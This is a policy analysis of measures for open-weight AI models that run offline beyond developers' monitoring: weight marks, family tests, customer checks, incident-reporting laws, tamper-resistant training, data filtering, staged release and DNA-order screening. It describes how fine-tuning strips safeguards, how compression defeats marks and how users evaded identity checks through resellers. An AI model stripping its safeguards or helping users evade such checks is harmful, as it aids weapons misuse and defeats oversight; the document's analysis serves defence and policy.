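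## Measures proposed for models that cannot be monitored

Better monitoring of closed models does nothing about the misuse of capable open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Some proposals try to restore some of the developer's visibility by tracing copies of a model or checking who obtains them. Others apply before release, while the developer can still test the model, change it or withhold it. A third group protects people regardless of which model an attacker used, for example by controlling the materials needed to make a weapon.

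| Measure | What it does | Effect on someone using an offline private computer |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in weights and family tests | Show which original a copy descends from | None until police have the disk |
| Tracking altered copies on public sites | Finds copies so that sites can remove them | Makes new copies harder to find; old ones still work |
| Customer checks | Link a download or a rented server to a name | At most, a name beside an old download |
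| Incident reports | Warn governments and other developers | None until somebody connects the model to the harm |
| Testing altered versions | Shows what people could turn the model into | Protects only if the developer then withholds or changes the model |
| Removing dangerous training material | Leaves the model ignorant of a subject | Lasts, unless the user supplies the missing knowledge |
| Tamper-resistant training | Makes safeguards harder to remove | Probably a short delay |
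| Staged release | Lets the developer watch early use | Ends when the weights come out |
| DNA-order checks, control of materials, disease surveillance | Obstruct an attack or reveal it sooner | The same as for any other attacker |

### Tracing copies and the people who obtain them

A developer can hide an identifying mark in a model's weights before releasing them. Casper and colleagues describe marks that make the model respond oddly to a particular input, and others that spread a faint pattern across the weights. An investigator who has a copy of the model can look for either kind. But ordinary changes such as compression can make some marks undetectable, and most of the self-hosted models that SentinelLABS saw on the internet were compressed.

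Even an unmarked copy usually resembles its original. Statistical tests can compare the weights of two models and judge whether somebody trained them independently. One comparison is cheap, but the number of possible pairs among n models grows quickly:

number of pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Comparing the 15,000 altered models that Casper found on Hugging Face with one another would take about 112 million comparisons. Comparing each one with 40 well-known originals would take only 600,000, but it wouldn't show which altered model descends from which. The tests also work less well on models made by merging several others.

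Police with a seized disk have a much easier job because they need to compare only one file with a few dozen originals. A hash identifies a file only if it exactly matches a known one, but a family test could still work on a version the suspect had altered himself, so it could help establish which model he used.

Websites that host models could use such tests to find altered copies whose uploaders don't say what they are. Casper and colleagues say these sites can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Licences do little to help, because restrictions on the original often disappear when someone posts a changed version, as Tse and colleagues note. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that their licence prohibited. Removing altered copies may still discourage casual users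 who can't find one elsewhere.

Because the developer no longer deals with the user, Tse and colleagues expect the sites that distribute models and the companies that host them to check customers instead. A cloud company could ask for proof of identity before renting out a server with eight large processors, and a download site could do the same before supplying a very capable model. Police could then find out whether a suspect had been a customer of either.

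In the cases Anthropic published in September, users got round such checks through resellers and the chikungunya platform, which let many people use accounts held in other names. Someone with a powerful desktop computer can run a model without a cloud company, and can get the weights from a friend.

Developers can also look for indirect signs of what private users are doing. Tse and colleagues suggest studying misuse of similar models that companies host, and sharing warnings between developers. If many people ask hosted models for help with a particular poison, some local users are probably asking too. But people who run models locally to avoid being watched may ask different questions, and a shared warning can't identify any of them.

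### What a developer must report when it cannot see use

The European Union, California and New York all have laws that require incident reporting. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how. Tse and colleagues note that these duties also cover openly licensed models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm. If someone dies, a company that has signed the code must report the incident within ten days of learning that its model was involved.

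The Code asks developers to look for incidents in outside sources such as police and press reports. This is sensible for a company with no usage records, which may have no other way to learn of them. Özcan and colleagues add that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor, the Code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on telling later users about the risks.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The law lists expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon as one route to such harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours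 after the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

None of these laws requires developers to monitor what people do on their own computers, and developers could hardly comply with one that did. The reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. Suppose a man poisons two colleagues in March with an offline model's help, and police find the conversations on his disk in November. The developer has nothing to report before November, and may have nothing to report afterwards if the police don't tell it what they found. In California, two victims would also be too few to meet the part of the definition that covers catastrophic harm.

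Some models that run on private machines may be too small for these laws. Engineers estimate the arithmetic needed to train a model as:

training operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of text fragments in the training data

Training a model with 120 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) would take about 10^25 operations. That is roughly the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk, but only a tenth of the 10^26 at which SB 53 starts to apply. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they take fewer operations to train than other models of the same size.

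Another question is who should report when a model has been altered. Tse and colleagues write that, under the EU rules, a person who changes a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects its abilities or systemic risk. Someone who uploads an altered model anonymously is unlikely to report to the EU authorities.

An incident report cannot lead to the recall of an open-weight model, as OpenAI acknowledged when it released its gpt-oss models. It could still help other developers and improve the next model. California also accepts reports from the public, which is useful because a hospital or police laboratory may know that a local model played a part in a poisoning long before the model's developer does.

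### Testing what people could turn a model into

Testing the official version of a model shows little about what it can do once somebody has removed its safeguards, so developers can alter their own model before release and test the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, training one version to be as capable as possible in biology and letting it browse the web. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that this version still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time.

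The same paper acknowledges that OpenAI might have underestimated the worst case because it gave the model only basic tools. METR (2025), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

Few developers seem to do as much. In the May 2026 RAND review by Paskov and colleagues, only one of 37 model families met all four criteria for testing. Casper and colleagues had earlier read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, but only the gpt-oss report described tests of altered versions. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing the model. Some developers may have taken these precautions without reporting them.

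Developers willing to run such tests have no agreed method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds it unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Tests on a small trial version of a model may also understate the full model's risk. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in bigger models.

NTIA argued in its report on open-weight models that the abilities of today's closed models are a good indicator of what open-weight models may later do. With open-weight models about four months behind closed ones, a government that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model in January might have until May to prepare for an open-weight model that has it. A developer that finds the same ability in a model it plans to release with open weights can prevent harm only by changing the model or not releasing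 it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

An altered model's abilities come mostly from what the original learned, so a developer can make it less dangerous by removing harmful material from the training data. The best evidence is *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered out material on dual-use biology. Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on that study, report that the filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. The resulting models resisted thousands of steps of further training intended to restore the knowledge.

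OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss and found that this made little difference. The results may depend on details that developers seldom publish, such as how much data they removed. Filtering seems to work better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic or for habits such as rudeness.

Choosing which documents to remove is also hard. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 100,000 contain dangerous biology. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones will leave 1,000 behind. If it also wrongly removes 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the developer loses about 10 million documents, some of which would have helped the model answer ordinary questions about medicine. The *Deep Ignorance* filter also removed many harmless documents. Larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that remain and so need a stricter filter, but researchers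 don't yet know how much stricter.

Someone running a filtered model on a private computer can supply the missing information by giving it a textbook or a scientific paper. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers supplied the relevant text. Filtering could hinder novices more than specialists, because novices might not know which papers to supply, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this with large models.

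A newer idea is to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model during training and withhold that part at release. A company could then give only vetted scientists access to its biology module and publish the rest of the model. Anthropic and AE Studio have worked on this kind of training, but according to Tse and colleagues, researchers have shown it only at small scale.

Tamper-resistant training starts with a finished model and tries to make its safeguards harder to remove. Most published claims for it have not held up in testing. Inventors often report that their method withstands thousands of steps of training meant to remove the safeguards, but the best independent result Casper and colleagues know of is several hundred steps. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which fewer than 100 training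 examples reversed attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that some methods also make the model worse at harmless work, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave them out. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* listed no tamper-resistant safeguards for Z.AI's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Even a good method may only raise the cost of altering a model from almost nothing to tens of dollars. Because one person can alter a model and share it with others, the safeguards have to defeat the most skilled person who tries.

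### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release lets an open-weight developer see as much of its users' activity as a closed provider can, until it publishes the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. Z.AI then gave more people access through a service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

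Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer see how the model is used, and a patient attacker can wait until then. Delaying the release still gives defenders some extra time, as does the lag in capability between open-weight and closed models.

Developers could stop short of full release. In a split deployment, users run part of the model on their own computers and the developer runs the rest, so nobody can use the model without connecting to the developer's computers. But the model is slower because the two parts must keep exchanging data, and an attacker might reconstruct the missing part. Encryption could in principle have a similar effect, but existing systems for running encrypted models can handle only tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than the 120 billion in a model that fits on a high-end desktop.

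### Measures that work whichever model an attacker used

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms, and check who the customer is and why they want it. These checks work the same way whether the customer got their plan from Claude, an altered model or a library. Tse and colleagues include making such checks mandatory among the measures that would help a society withstand capable open-weight models.

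Screening DNA orders can't stop someone who uses a supplier that doesn't screen, or who takes an organism from nature or from the laboratory where they work. It is also irrelevant to most chemical poisons. Screening that looks for similarity to known sequences may miss new designs, which is a particular concern now that models can write protein sequences.

Controls on materials and equipment cover more kinds of attack, but an investigation in the United States shows how much they can miss. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* describes a raid in January 2026 on a house in Las Vegas that contained refrigerators, laboratory equipment and bottles of unknown liquid. The man responsible had also run an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, where officials found thousands of vials of biological material in 2023. They had known since then that he might have connections in Las Vegas,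 but they found the house only after a separate tip. Neither discovery shows that he was planning an attack, but together they suggest that someone planning one could have gone unnoticed for years.

The essay argues that knowledge has been the main obstacle for would-be attackers. Its example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with money and motivation whose 1993 anthrax attack failed, partly because it used the wrong bacterial strain. A good model might have pointed out the mistake but could not have supplied the right strain, so the example also supports guarding materials.

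Disease surveillance helps officials respond after an attack has begun. Hospitals and laboratories report unusual illnesses so that officials can notice a pattern. In 2001, 16 days passed between the postmark on the first anthrax letters and the first announced case. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, but a contagious disease that began with 10 cases and doubled every four days would reach 160 cases in the same 16 days. If officials noticed it eight days sooner, they would face 40 cases.

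Earlier detection would also bring investigators to the scene sooner, while a suspect might still have his computer. Surveillance can't save the first victims, though, and most of the harm from a chemical attack may be over before any report arrives. Detecting an outbreak quickly also doesn't show that somebody caused it, especially when the disease occurs naturally, as chikungunya does.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

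On 24 July 2026, a group of companies published an open letter arguing that the United States should not restrict open-weight models. CBS News counted more than 70 signatories, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by early August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI, whose models are mostly closed, signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not.

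Much of Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is about money and control. It argues that open weights let universities, start-ups and public bodies build on advanced models without paying the highest prices, and let customers control their own data and avoid depending on one provider. Several signatories sell chips or cloud services, so they profit when more organisations run models themselves.

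The companies also argue that open weights help safety, because more people can examine the models for faults and defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and respond to threats. They point out that closed models can be breached, be misused or fail in ways that outsiders can't see. This is also a fair criticism of provider investigations, since outsiders can seldom check what a provider says it found.

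The letter admits that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but its examples of defence come from software. It doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, although defending against a new virus takes much longer than repairing a program.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic opposes such a ban. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, and argues that a ban on business use would do nothing to stop terrorists, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

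He proposes mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models would be exempt. He also wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China and action against large-scale distillation. He doubts that wide access to models would help defenders more than attackers in biology. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if testing kept strong competitors off the market, though its own models would face the same rule.

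Neither side wants a general ban, and both would address distillation with targeted rules, so they agree on more than the coverage suggested. They differ over what should justify a restriction. The letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Anthropic wants tests to identify dangers before they cause harm.

The letter's standard works well for harms that happen often and leave evidence, but not for biological attacks with local models, which are rare and may never be traced to a model. Several attacks could occur before a government had the demonstrated case it was waiting for. Anthropic's standard relies on tests that are poor at showing whether a high-scoring model would help anybody in a laboratory. If applied strictly, it could keep a useful model from millions of people because of its score on a multiple-choice test.

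### The privacy case for local running

Innocent people also have good reasons to want a model that nobody can monitor. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts, marriages and legal troubles. A provider that keeps those conversations may have to give them to a court, and a thief may steal them. A clinic can use a local model to summarise patients' notes without sending them to another company. Tse and colleagues count this kind of private use among the benefits of open weights.

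Government surveillance and censorship are further reasons to run models locally. A surveillance platform in Mali identifies people who use encryption, so a journalist there might reasonably prefer to ask questions offline. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* notes that Chinese companies have become the leading distributors of models that evade their own government's censorship, because nobody can filter a copy that runs on a private machine. A safeguard that let developers monitor private machines would expose journalists as well as poisoners.

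A law could require local programs to keep logs or report suspicious questions. Most honest users would comply and lose their privacy. Someone planning a murder could use an older program or switch the reporting off, just as they could disable any filter that comes with a downloaded model. The police would receive a vast number of reports about novelists, students and worried parents, but few about the people they were looking for.

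Police can still seize a computer used to run a model locally, along with any conversations saved on it, once they have a reason to suspect its owner. Many people would consider that the right balance between privacy and policing for ordinary crime, but it is harder to accept when a single undetected project could start an epidemic.

### Proposals for tighter limits

Some writers want governments or developers to restrict the release of the most capable models. Özcan and colleagues propose release tiers, under which developers may open a model further only as they produce evidence that the risks are under control. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones, with full release for the safest, restricted or staged release for the middle group, and no release for models that cross a red line. They would also set lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody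 can add protections to an open-weight model after its release.

*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* sets out four levels of possible US action on biological risk. Three would apply only if the government concluded that open-weight models posed an unacceptable risk, and the author hopes that better safeguards will make all of them unnecessary. The government may not be collecting the evidence it would need to reach that conclusion. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves these models out, and argues for including them.

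Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) objects that American rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed models at home and give other countries the lead in open ones. The objection is serious on practical as well as economic grounds, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and people in the United States can run them as easily as American ones. A limit that only American developers obeyed would reduce the number of capable models without keeping the best ones off private computers.

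Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls managing open-weight risks an area of mutual interest between countries. Z.AI has given some support to this hope by helping write a framework under which developers would hold back their most dangerous models, and by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. But it also released GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, and an agreement reached now would not remove that model from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.
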